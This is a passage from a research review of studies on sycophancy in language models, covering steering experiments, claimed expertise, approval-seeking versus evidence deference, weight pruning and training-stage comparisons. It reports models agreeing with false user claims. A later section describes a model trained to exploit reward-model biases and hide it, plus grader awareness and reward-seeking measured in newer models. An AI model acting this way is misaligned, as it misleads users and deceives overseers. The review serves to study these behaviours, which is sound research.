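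They then steered the two Llama models by adding multiples of the probes' weight vectors. The table shows how many of the seven combinations of steered model and scoring model had a statistically significant trend in each ELEPHANT score as the researchers strengthened an assumption.

| Strengthened assumption | Validation | Indirectness | Acceptance of framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants emotional support | 7 up | 7 up | None |
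| User is right | 2 up | 1 down | 3 up |
| User wants information or guidance | 7 down | 2 up, 1 down | 6 down |
| User wants objectivity | None | 6 up | None |

The vectors for emotional support and information have consistent effects on validation, as the hypothesis predicts. But strengthening the assumption that a user wants emotional support made the replies warmer and vaguer without reliably making the model accept the user's premise. The information vector reduced acceptance of the user's framing, though Cheng and colleagues describe the overall change as small. The trends are rank correlations, which measure how steadily a score moved but not by how much.

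Steering the model toward the assumption that the user wants an objective verdict made its replies more indirect, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A model that makes this assumption should presumably give such a verdict. The researchers suggest that reducing objectivity makes replies more opinionated and therefore more direct. That is plausible, but it would mean that the vector changes the style of the text without the model inferring what the user wants.

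They also prompted the steered models to state their assumptions again. The stated assumption shifted as expected for 17 of the 27 probes on the larger model but only 15 of the 36 on the smaller one. Judging by these answers, many of the vectors did not reliably change the inference they were supposed to control.

As a baseline, the researchers trained other probes directly on sycophancy labels. Steering with these reduced sycophancy by a similar amount but lowered the quality of the replies much more. The largest drop in quality, as measured by a reward model, was more than 50% with the sycophancy probes and about 10% with the assumption probes.

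Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that assumptions mediate sycophancy. The result is useful to developers, but I would expect the same pattern if the assumption vectors disturbed fewer unrelated features. The researchers caution that another internal variable could be responsible, or that the probes may have captured language that often accompanies an assumption.

### Weak effects on factual sycophancy

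On trivia questions, most of the assumption vectors had no significant effect on how often a user's false suggestion changed the model's answer. Steering toward objectivity increased factual sycophancy, again contrary to the prediction. Cheng and colleagues point out that changing an assumption can't supply knowledge the model lacks. They also note that they scored these answers by matching text patterns, which is error-prone.

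The models' stated assumptions suggest another reason. The average score for wanting emotional support was about 0.05 on the trivia questions, compared with 0.63 to 0.73 on the three social datasets, so this assumption is unlikely to be the cause of factual sycophancy. The models also gave users a score of 0.78 for being right when the users suggested a correct answer and 0.25 when they suggested an incorrect one, so the models usually didn't mistake false suggestions for true ones.

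The model's inference that the user is seeking validation remains a possible cause of sycophancy. The score for this inference averaged 0.16 on the plain questions and 0.49 when the user suggested a wrong answer, but it was even higher (0.57) when the suggestion was correct. These averages include both sycophantic and honest replies, so a comparison using only the questions on which the model was sycophantic would be more informative.

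### What people expect from an AI

A model could read a message correctly and still misjudge what the user wants from a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 48 messages worded to seek reassurance, such as "This headache is probably nothing, right?", and 50 of the Reddit posts. One group judged what kind of support the writer wanted. Another group imagined sending the same message to an AI and said what they would expect from it.

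For the reassurance-seeking messages, 94% of the answers in the first group were emotional support or validation, compared with 58% in the second. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models' validation-seeking scores averaged above 0.72 for both sets, which is closer to how people interpret messages to other humans.

The two groups answered different questions, though. Someone could want comfort from a chatbot without expecting to get it. A follow-up avoided this problem by having annotators infer the writer's intentions from either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". They again thought writers addressing an AI wanted more information and practical help. Cheng and colleagues warn that what people say they expect may still differ from what they prefer.

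They attribute the gap to training on conversations between humans, in which reassurance is often the right response. This is a reasonable explanation of why models might overestimate the desire for validation, but the paper does not test it by changing the training data.

### Training a model on different descriptions of users

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed the training data by fine-tuning copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic news articles, research papers, forum threads and other documents about how people use chatbots. The documents for each copy described the same tasks but attributed a different main motive to the users. The researchers then gave the models 300 requests for advice and used Cheng and colleagues' prompts to elicit their assumptions.

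The copy trained to expect exploitative users assumed more validation-seeking and less objectivity-seeking than the other models did, yet it had the lowest scores on all three ELEPHANT criteria. If assumed validation-seeking were enough to produce sycophancy, this copy should have been the most sycophantic.

| Main motive of users in the documents | Correlation between assumed validation-seeking and validation in the reply |
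|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.31 |
| Helping others | 0.15 |
| Advancing their own legitimate goals | 0.34 |
| Completing a task | 0.35 |
| Exploiting others | −0.02 |

The link held in the original model and in three of the copies, though it was weaker in one of the three. In the copy trained on exploitative users, the link disappeared, and the assumption that the user was right predicted validation instead, with a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.28 in the original.

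The models' descriptions of users suggest why. When a user asked whether it would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate a cheaper car repair, the original model described her as feeling unappreciated. The copy trained on exploitative users described her as using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage". A model might infer that such a person wants validation without tending to provide it.

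There are also more mundane explanations. This copy may have given nearly every user a high score for validation-seeking, which would leave little variation to correlate with anything. It may also have validated people less because the training made it generally hostile. On another test, it attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, and it scored higher on measures of narcissism and psychopathy. Kumar and colleagues found the same drop in validation and acceptance of framing in OLMo 3.1 32B, so the drop is less likely to be specific to Qwen, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

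### Does claimed expertise matter?

On factual questions, sycophancy may depend on how much the model infers the user knows. Wang and colleagues tested this by having users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts before naming a wrong answer. They report that stated expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4% in any model, and conclude that models don't encode it. But their detailed results show a larger rise in Pythia, from 51.3% for beginners to 58.5% for experts. The other six models agreed with experts about as often as with beginners, or slightly less often.

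The claim that models don't encode expertise rests on weak evidence. The researchers reduced the final-layer activations to a few main dimensions and compared the average positions of four groups of prompts. The three expertise levels were close together, while prompts with no stated expertise lay in the opposite direction. This kind of analysis highlights the largest difference between prompts, which is probably whether they have an introduction, so it could miss smaller differences between expertise levels.

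For example, suppose the expertise levels sit at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 along the main axis, and the prompts without an introduction sit at −3.3. On that axis, the expertise levels have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other and −1 with the prompts without an introduction, even if a probe could easily tell the levels apart. Training such a probe, preferably on earlier layers too, would be a more direct test.

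Joswin and colleagues found that the effect of a wrong hint on medical questions depended strongly on the seniority of its source. On questions that the models answered correctly without a hint, a wrong hint from a board-certified physician reduced accuracy to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma. The same hint had less effect when it came from a chief resident, even less from a third-year medical student, and least from a first-year student. In Gemma, the physician's and the first-year student's hints also shifted activations in different directions, with a cosine similarity of only 0.57 between the average shifts.

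Joswin and colleagues offer three explanations for the conflict. First, the experts in their study had recognized professional roles, while those in Wang and colleagues' earlier study had generic descriptions, such as being able to work independently on common tasks. Second, Joswin and colleagues always matched the expert's field to the question, which they say the earlier study did not, though Wang and colleagues' description of their method is ambiguous on this point. Third, the hints in the newer study came from a third party, while users in the earlier study vouched for themselves, and a model may give less weight to users' claims about themselves.

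Wang and colleagues' results partly support the third explanation. When they attributed the opinion to someone else, the four instruction-tuned models agreed with experts 6 to 11 percentage points more often than with beginners. Llama agreed with beginners 23.9% of the time and with experts 35.3% of the time. So these models respond to expertise, but not when users claimed it for themselves in this format.

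But users can also gain influence by claiming expertise. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models and 500 medical questions. Users introduced a false claim with a phrase such as "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that..." When users challenged a correct answer the model had already given, the model gave in to laypeople 5.1% of the time, nurses 5.8%, medical students 8.2% and physicians 9.0%. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in to a physician were 2.62 times those for a layperson.

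The order doesn't strictly follow expertise, since medical students had more influence than nurses and, in Mistral Small and Qwen2.5 72B, more than physicians. The models may be responding to how strongly a role suggests medicine and doctors rather than to a careful estimate of what the user knows. Still, a recognized role in the right field clearly can matter when users state it in the first person, so how the expertise is worded probably explains much of the conflict.

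A more basic difference is that the physician in Joswin and colleagues' prompts isn't the user, so deferring to that physician need not involve pleasing anyone in the conversation. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) compared a wrong answer from "the verified source" with the same answer from a user claiming to be a domain expert. Attributing the answer to the source changed more responses in most of the eight models they tested.

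They then computed a direction for each kind of prompt and removed it from the activations. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often Qwen3.5 27B accepted the wrong answer.

| Removed direction | Answer from source | Answer from user |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |

Each direction mainly affected its own kind of prompt, and the pattern was similar in two other models. Deference to a source and deference to a user therefore seem to rely on partly separate representations, and Joswin and colleagues' hierarchy may not apply to users. But Kumar and Chopra computed the user direction by comparing prompts with and without the expert user's claim, so the direction could represent any user's claim, whether or not the user is an expert. Comparing expert users with ordinary users would isolate the effect of expertise.

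Some deference to experts is sensible, especially when a model is unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested whether uncertainty explains all of it. They sampled a model's answer to each question up to 100 times and treated the model as certain if every answer was the same. Models that were certain by this measure still switched to a user's suggestion in 10% to 29% of cases on average, depending on the subject, and did so more often when the user seemed to be an expert. Some of the answers they abandoned were wrong, though, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

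Expertise changes how reliable a claim seems, so its effect tells us little about whether a model wants the user's approval.

### Misjudged helpfulness or approval-seeking

If a model comforts someone because it wrongly inferred that they asked for comfort, this could be an honest mistake about how to help, or it could be approval-seeking. Cheng and colleagues' strongest results fit either explanation because they concern warmth, which often requires no false statement. Effects on false claims would be better evidence of approval-seeking, but those effects were weak.

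Varying what the user seems to want isn't enough to distinguish a helpful model from an approval-seeking one, because both would respond to the change. *SyPS* (2026) reports that sycophancy varies with social cues in prompts, and notes that real users may express distress, seek validation or ask for independent judgment. These cues change what the user would like to hear, but they also change what kind of help the user seems to be asking for.

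A better experiment would keep the requested help the same and change only how the user is likely to react. For example, two users could submit the same flawed business plan, say they will invest their savings in it tomorrow, and ask for an accurate verdict. One user mentions being grateful to a friend who found a mistake in an earlier draft, while the other mentions having stopped speaking to a friend who did the same.

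If only helpfulness drives the model's answers, both users should get the same verdict, though perhaps in a different tone. An approval-seeking model should be more likely to tell the resentful user that the plan is sound. The researchers would also need versions with a good plan, to detect a model that criticizes every plan.

The model might, however, take the resentment as evidence that this user doesn't want an accurate verdict. Researchers could check this by asking the model in a separate run what each user needs, and keeping only the pairs for which it gives the same answer for both users. They could also vary how much money is at stake. A larger sum makes false reassurance more harmful, which should push a helpful model toward honesty, but it doesn't make praise less pleasant to hear.

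If the verdicts still differed, the next step would be to compute a direction from the difference between the model's activations for grateful and resentful users. Adding this direction to the model's activations should change its verdict on the flawed plan but not its account of what the user needs. None of the assumption vectors tested so far has met that standard.

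## Telling approval-seeking apart from deference to information

When a user writes "I believe the answer is B" and a model abandons the right answer for B, the model may be trying to please the user, or it may be giving the user's statement too much weight as evidence. Shapira and colleagues favor the second explanation for factual sycophancy and think researchers have overemphasized the role of the user's approval.

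Approval-seeking and deference to information predict the same wrong answer. Their predictions differ when researchers keep the claim the same and change who makes it or who will see the reply.

| Change | If the model seeks the user's approval | If the model overweights claims as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else makes the claim | It mostly ignores the claim | It still follows the claim, especially from a credible speaker |
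| The source's stated accuracy rises | Little changes | It follows the claim more often |
| A credible source contradicts the user | It sides with the user | It sides with the source |
| The user can't see the answer | It gives in less | It gives in as often as before |

A model could both seek approval and defer to information. Results that match the right-hand column would show that it treats claims as evidence, but they wouldn't rule out a smaller role for approval-seeking.

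### How far a claim should move an answer

Following a false claim can be reasonable. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives D a probability of 90% and B a probability of 5%, so the odds are 18 to 1 in favor of D. A source then says the answer is B. If the source is right with probability *p* and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine options, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of B against D by

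9*p* / (1 − *p*)

For a source that is right 20% of the time, this factor is 2.25, and D remains more likely than B by 8 to 1. At 50%, the factor is 9, and D is still more likely by 2 to 1. At 90%, the factor is 81 and B becomes more likely by 4.5 to 1, so the model should switch to B even if D happens to be correct. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer was right.

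A bare "I believe" has no known accuracy rate, so nobody can calculate exactly how much it should count as evidence, but it should presumably count for less than a textbook.

### Changing who makes the claim

Shapira and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to test Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make that option tempting, they chose the wrong answer that Llama 3.3 70B rated most likely. They attributed the endorsement to the user, an acquaintance with no credentials, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

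The models followed false claims from every type of source, but they followed credible sources far more often than they followed users. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. Results from the lookup tool were especially persuasive. Most models were nearly as persuaded when the user merely reported what the tool had returned, so the apparent evidence seems to matter more than who or what delivers it.

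Users had more influence on the models than uncredentialed third parties did. Like the similar gap that Wang and colleagues found, this could reflect approval-seeking or a tendency to treat users as more reliable than a passing acquaintance.

In another test, each prompt included a user and a credible source who backed different wrong answers. The researchers repeated each prompt with the two answers swapped, so that neither side always had the more plausible one. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. This is hard to reconcile with a model that puts the user's approval first. It is weaker evidence against a milder tendency to please, because a professor's opinion also gives the model a polite way to disagree.

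### Hiding the answer from the user

The most direct test of approval-seeking changed only who would see the model's answer. In one condition, Shapira and colleagues told the model that the user would see its answer and could respond. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer and that the user would never learn it. Both prompts stated that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

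To test whether the models had ignored the instructions about the audience, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and had them play a small game. Choosing "RELAY" earned points only if the user received the response, while "SAFE" earned a fixed number of points regardless, so for some payoffs the better choice depended on the audience. The checks confirmed that the models understood the audience condition and could use it when it affected which choice was better.

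This is evidence against the explanation that the models give in only when the user can see their answer. But training on approval may have rewarded agreement and left the models with a habit of agreeing that doesn't depend on estimating anyone's reaction. The models may also have processed the statement that the answer was private without treating it as true.

A model that was trying to satisfy the grader, and believed the scoring rule in its instructions, should have ignored the user's unsupported claim in both conditions. The models still gave in, which suggests that they were not flexibly adjusting their answers to the grader's stated standard.

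### Resisting users and resisting evidence

Shapira and colleagues then added questions that the models had initially answered incorrectly, and had the user or a reliable source suggest the right answer. These questions made up half of the new test. On this test, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Opus 5 only 21%. When a reliable source made the suggestion, the rates were 98% and 27%.

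Opus 5 would score much better than Sonnet on an ordinary sycophancy test. But even if every one of its switches toward a reliable source had fixed a mistake, it would still have rejected nearly half of the useful corrections it was offered. It also distinguished less between users and reliable sources, with a gap of 6 percentage points compared with Sonnet's 20.

Opus may have been more confident in its answers. In the example above, a model that gave D a probability of 99.9% should keep its answer even when a source with 90% accuracy disagrees. Differences in confidence could therefore explain why models that follow users more often also tend to follow sources more often.

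The researchers compared each model with and without measures against sycophancy. They used two system prompts that mentioned only the user, plus activation steering for the open-weight models. Telling a model not to defer to users can evidently make it defer less to reliable sources too. The measures that most reduced one kind of deference also tended to most reduce the other, with a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones.

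### Removing 1,000 weights

Two behaviors can be correlated without sharing any internal mechanism. Shapira and colleagues therefore looked for weights that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, set them to zero, and checked what else changed.

They collected 512 examples for each model in which it gave in to a user's wrong suggestion or expression of doubt. For each weight *w*, they estimated the effect of removing it as

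−*w* · ∂*ℓ*/∂*w*

where *ℓ* is the model's loss on the sycophantic answer. A higher loss means that the answer is less likely. If *w* is 0.2 and the derivative is −0.05, for example, removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.01. They averaged this estimate over the examples to rank the weights.

They made a similar calculation on ordinary questions and instructions, and protected the weights that mattered most there. They then removed the 1,000 highest-ranked of the remaining billions of weights. None of the examples used to select these weights contained a correct suggestion or a claim from an outside source.

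On new questions with the same kinds of prompt, Llama gave in 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen gave in 29.4% of the time, down from 51.3%. Removing random weights of similar size from the same matrices had almost no effect. The models mostly kept their other abilities, though Qwen's MMLU score fell from 67.9% to 64.3%.

The pruning also weakened useful corrections. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the suggested answer before and after pruning.

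| Claim | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source suggests a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| User suggests the right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| Reliable source suggests the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of a reliable correction by 53%, but reduced the effect of a user's false claim, its intended target, by only 35%. Pruning was somewhat selective in Qwen, where it reduced the effect of a reliable correction by 25% and that of a false claim by 42%. Both models could still learn the meanings of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so the damage was not a general failure to use context.

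The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. This selected 38.8% of the same 1,000 weights in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples recovered 84.7% of the original weights in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen, which are more realistic ceilings for the overlap than 100%. A selection based on factual recall shared only about 1% of its weights with the sycophancy selection.

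### What the overlap leaves open

Unlike the other prompts, the factual-recall questions contained neither a claim nor answer options. In the sycophancy and reliable-source prompts, somebody names an option and the model repeats it, so some of the shared weights may just help the model select whichever option the prompt has singled out. That would fit the opinion heads, which seem to carry a pointer to an option. Researchers could test this by singling out an option for an irrelevant reason, such as "Option B is the longest", and selecting weights from cases where the model then chose it.

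Most of the selected weights were not shared. Some of the difference is noise in the selection, but some of these weights could be specific to pleasing users. Pruning only the unshared weights would test this. If the model then resisted users but still accepted corrections from textbooks, the two behaviors would be at least partly separable.

The pruning experiments also used much smaller models than the audience experiment did, and no model was tested in both. Frontier models might have a more specialized mechanism.

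The pruning also did not reliably reduce other forms of sycophancy. The average score on ELEPHANT's open-ended questions fell from 93.7% to 92.7% in Llama and from 96.3% to 94.7% in Qwen. Overly positive feedback on users' work stayed about the same in Llama (49.4% before and 49.9% after) and rose from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. So even if overweighted evidence explains factual sycophancy, flattery and emotional validation may have another cause.

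### Wishes that carry no evidence

Some of Shapira and colleagues' results fit the evidence explanation less well. To test whether the pruning generalized, they included users who stated a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B" or "I really want the answer to be B." Such a wish gives the model no evidence that B is true.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model gave in with no intervention, after pruning, and with a system prompt that told the unpruned model not to be overly agreeable and to check the user's claims.

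| What the user expresses | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A belief or a doubt | 57.4 / 37.5 / 21.8 | 51.3 / 29.4 / 48.3 |
| A wish | 57.7 / 38.7 / 4.3 | 73.6 / 36.0 / 41.8 |
| An argument | 89.7 / 55.4 / 79.2 | 72.1 / 45.5 / 70.1 |

In Llama, wishes such as "Please let it be B" changed about as many answers as beliefs and doubts did, and in Qwen they changed many more. A model that only gave evidence too much weight should hardly have responded to wishes. This is probably the study's best evidence for something closer to approval-seeking, although a model might also treat that wording as an instruction and follow it.

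The system prompt reduced the effect of wishes much more than the effect of arguments, so models can treat the two differently. The prompt also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 57.0% to 35.9%, so it may have disrupted the answers in other ways. Pruning, by contrast, reduced the effects of beliefs, wishes and arguments alike. The pruned weights may therefore help the model move toward whichever option the prompt favors, whether or not it gives evidence for that option.

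The wishes came from small models in a setting where the user would see the answer. Repeating the audience test with wishes instead of beliefs would be more informative, because hiding the answer from the user removes the main reason to satisfy a wish, but an instruction would still apply.

### Comparing users with strangers

A user's opinion can be evidence even when there is no agreed correct answer. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate an opinion's value as evidence from its social influence. They asked models to estimate how likely a conversation was to end in a certain way, whether an action was moral, and whether it would be acceptable in a given country. Each prompt contained no opinion, an opinion from a named stranger, or the same opinion from the user.

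The table shows how far each opinion shifted the log-odds of the outcome it favored.

| Model | Adding a stranger's opinion | Changing the stranger to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The user had significantly more influence than the stranger in every model, which is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' comparison. The size of the effect varied a lot. A shift of 1.16 raises a probability of 50% to 76%, while a shift of 0.07 raises it to just under 52%.

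Atwell and colleagues count the user's extra influence as sycophancy. This assumes that a user and a stranger with a randomly chosen first name deserve the same weight. That is reasonable for predicting the end of someone else's conversation, but less so when the user has firsthand knowledge.

They also compared the models' estimates with Bayes' rule. Each model gave a prior probability for an outcome *X*, and estimated how likely some piece of evidence *E* would be if *X* were true or false. The consistent probability after seeing the evidence is

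*P*\*(*X*|*E*) = *P*(*E*|*X*)*P*(*X*) / [*P*(*E*|*X*)*P*(*X*) + *P*(*E*|¬*X*)(1 − *P*(*X*))]

If a model gives *P*(*X*) = 0.4, *P*(*E*|*X*) = 0.6 and *P*(*E*|¬*X*) = 0.3, Bayes' rule gives *P*(*X*|*E*) = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or about 0.57. Suppose the model answers 0.65 after seeing the evidence, and 0.75 once the user has also predicted *X*. The user's prediction has increased the model's error from 0.08 to 0.18. If the model had answered 0.45 and then 0.55, the user's prediction would have reduced the error, but only by chance.

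Users' opinions tended to increase the model's error when it had already overreacted to the evidence, and to reduce the error when it had underreacted. The increase follows almost automatically, because raising an estimate that is already too high moves it further from the target.

A more serious limitation is that *E* describes the situation but not the user's opinion. The formula therefore gives that opinion no weight and treats even a sensible response to it as a departure from the Bayesian answer. To judge whether a model overweights users' opinions, researchers would also need the model's estimates of how likely this user is to predict *X* when *X* is true and when it is false.

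One of the study's attempts to reduce sycophancy shows why the stranger is a useful control. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on its most consistent estimates reduced the user's extra influence from 1.16 to 0.12, but mostly by teaching the model to treat strangers more like users. The stranger's influence rose from −0.04 to 0.66, and the total effect of adding the user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78.

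### A model trained to exploit its raters

Researchers can also study a model they know was trained to please the rater. Marks and colleagues built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe how that model was made and use it to test their own method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

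The model is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

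Sparse autoencoders gave mixed results on this model. Earlier work found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle layer, often active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. AI agents investigating the model could find the cause of its behavior with an autoencoder trained on data that included the fictional documents, but not with one trained without them. An autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on generic text had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

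An autoencoder can make a model that exploits its raters look like it has a set of unrelated habits. Failing to find a feature for approval in an ordinary chatbot is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbot has no computation for approval.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a *natural language autoencoder*, which uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Its descriptions of the same model's activations mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study, even though the autoencoder's own training text contained no documents about it. Agents with this tool could identify the cause without searching the training data.

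However, the describing model started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the fictional study. It could have detected signs of chocolate in an activation and filled in the rest from what it had learned. The descriptions also depended on the layer, and those from two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. This would fit a general representation in the middle layers that triggers specific behaviors later. To test this, researchers would have to remove the general representation and see whether the behaviors disappeared together.

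This model's training included a written account of what raters like, whereas an ordinary chatbot has to infer this from their scores and may learn only to produce responses that score well.

### Graders inside newer models

Models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning seem to learn something about their graders. OpenAI found that as some capabilities-focused training runs progressed, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they were being rewarded, graded or overseen. Written reasoning can be a poor guide to what drives an answer, so researchers have also looked at activations.

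In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to measure *grader awareness*, meaning internal signs that the model expects its work to be graded. This awareness rose during training, mainly in coding tasks where another model judged style and could be exploited. Sparse autoencoders again did not detect it.

Anthropic then computed steering vectors from pairs of short prompts, such as "The Assistant is writing code" with and without a statement that the code would be graded. Steering against grader awareness made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its good conduct or announce that it had followed instructions. It also lowered the model's reward, and the largest drop came from the vector whose prompts referred most specifically to exploiting a judge through style.

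This is close to what an approval-seeking computation would look like, because the model represents a judge and weakening that representation reduces behavior the judge rewards. But the changes mostly affected presentation, and Anthropic did not test whether the model agreed with fewer false claims. Grader awareness was also low in transcripts from real use inside the company. Making training prompts look more like real use made the three habits less common but reduced grader awareness only modestly, so other causes must contribute to the habits.

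A simpler experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed what Claude Opus 4.6 represented as being rewarded. A user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of the relevant activation and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions and used the difference as a steering vector. This produced odd answers more often than a random vector did. However, the model may have treated the explicit formula as an instruction, and its behavior was sensitive to the exact prompt.

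Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, avoided placing the reward in the prompt. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on fictional documents. In one set, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies used the style:

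grader gap = rate(graders like it, users don't) − rate(users like it, graders don't)

If the first copy used list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favor.

The researchers applied this method to checkpoints of o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. In two honesty tests, the late checkpoint's behavior also depended much more than the early one's on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or completing the task.

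To validate the method, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. It can therefore distinguish pleasing a user from pleasing a rater, which Shapira and colleagues' audience test could do only indirectly.

The LessWrong essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that Claude Opus does not act as if it wanted to satisfy the user or even fool a judge, and is instead "just obeying an overpowering urge". A reply cites experiments by Højmark and colleagues in which changing what late o3 checkpoints believed about graders changed their behavior. This is good evidence against a fixed urge in those checkpoints, but the experiments did not include Opus, and different training could produce a habit in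 one model and reward-seeking in another.

The same method could test factual sycophancy. One copy of a chatbot would learn that raters reward agreement with mistaken users while users prefer correction, and another would learn the reverse. If the first copy agreed with more false claims, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot seeks raters' approval. If the second copy did, the chatbot would more likely be seeking the user's approval. If both kept agreeing at the same rate, a fixed habit or too much trust in the user's claims would be a better explanation.

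## Finding the training stage at which the sycophantic components arise

If preference optimization builds the components behind sycophancy, developers could block them at that stage, but if the components already exist after pretraining, later training can only weaken or redirect them. For example, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) penalized OLMo 3's reliance on a sycophancy direction during preference optimization. The penalty stopped the model from becoming more sycophantic but did not remove the sycophancy it already had.

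The stage at which a component arises also matters for the search for an approval-seeking computation. Nobody scores a model's answers during pretraining, so a component that already exists when pretraining ends can't have developed because it pleased raters. The model could still have learned it from text in which people please each other.

### Comparing checkpoints of one model

The developers of a few open models publish a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model's weights, after each stage of training. Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces the *base model*. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains it on example answers. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains it on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Researchers run the same test on every checkpoint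 and attribute any change from one checkpoint to the next to the training stage between them.

Base models make this difficult, because they haven't learned the chat format and may ramble or ignore the user. Another problem is that post-training makes models more confident, which changes how often they switch answers even if users influence them just as much. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate confidence from influence with two quantities:

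lead = ln *P*(model's own answer) − ln *P*(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

A model switches to the user's suggested answer only if the suggestion's push toward that answer is at least as large as the original answer's lead over it. Suppose a suggestion pushes both a base model and its released version by 3. If the original answer led by 2 in the base model and by 6 in the released model, only the base model switches. The released model looks less sycophantic even though the suggestion pushed both models equally.

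Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on four multiple-choice datasets. Post-training multiplied the top answer's typical lead over the second-best by 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and dataset, so comparing switching rates alone would have been misleading.

### What pretraining leaves behind

The most direct evidence about components comes from Chen and colleagues, who looked for their opinion heads in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The base and instruction-tuned models share an architecture, so they could be compared head by head. Because a base model has no chat format and no settled convention about who "I" refers to, Chen and colleagues gave it plain text with the bare claim "The answer is (B)." They gave the instruction-tuned model the same wording in its usual chat format.

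| | Early heads | Answer-retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the ten strongest in each model | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between the models' head effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of tuned effects against base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base → tuned | 0.051 → 0.116 | 0.117 → 0.118 |

Post-training therefore didn't create the opinion heads. Chen and colleagues conclude that it amplified them while leaving answer retrieval almost untouched.

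The doubling probably overstates the amplification, because it averages the ten early heads that were strongest in the tuned model, and heads selected for being strong in one model tend to look weaker in the other. The slope of 1.33 is less affected because it uses all the early heads. Selecting the heads on half of the questions and measuring them on the other half would be fairer.

The effects are also shares of the opinion's total influence, so a head's share can double without the opinion changing the answer any more than before. Yao and colleagues found that in the Llama 3.1 lineage, opinions from users and professors influenced the answer about as much after post-training as in the base model, so post-training may have concentrated the same influence in fewer heads.

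Llama's developers released no checkpoint between the base and instruction-tuned models, so this comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference optimization. Comparing Tülu 3's checkpoints could, because Tülu 3 starts from the same Llama base and has a published checkpoint for each stage.

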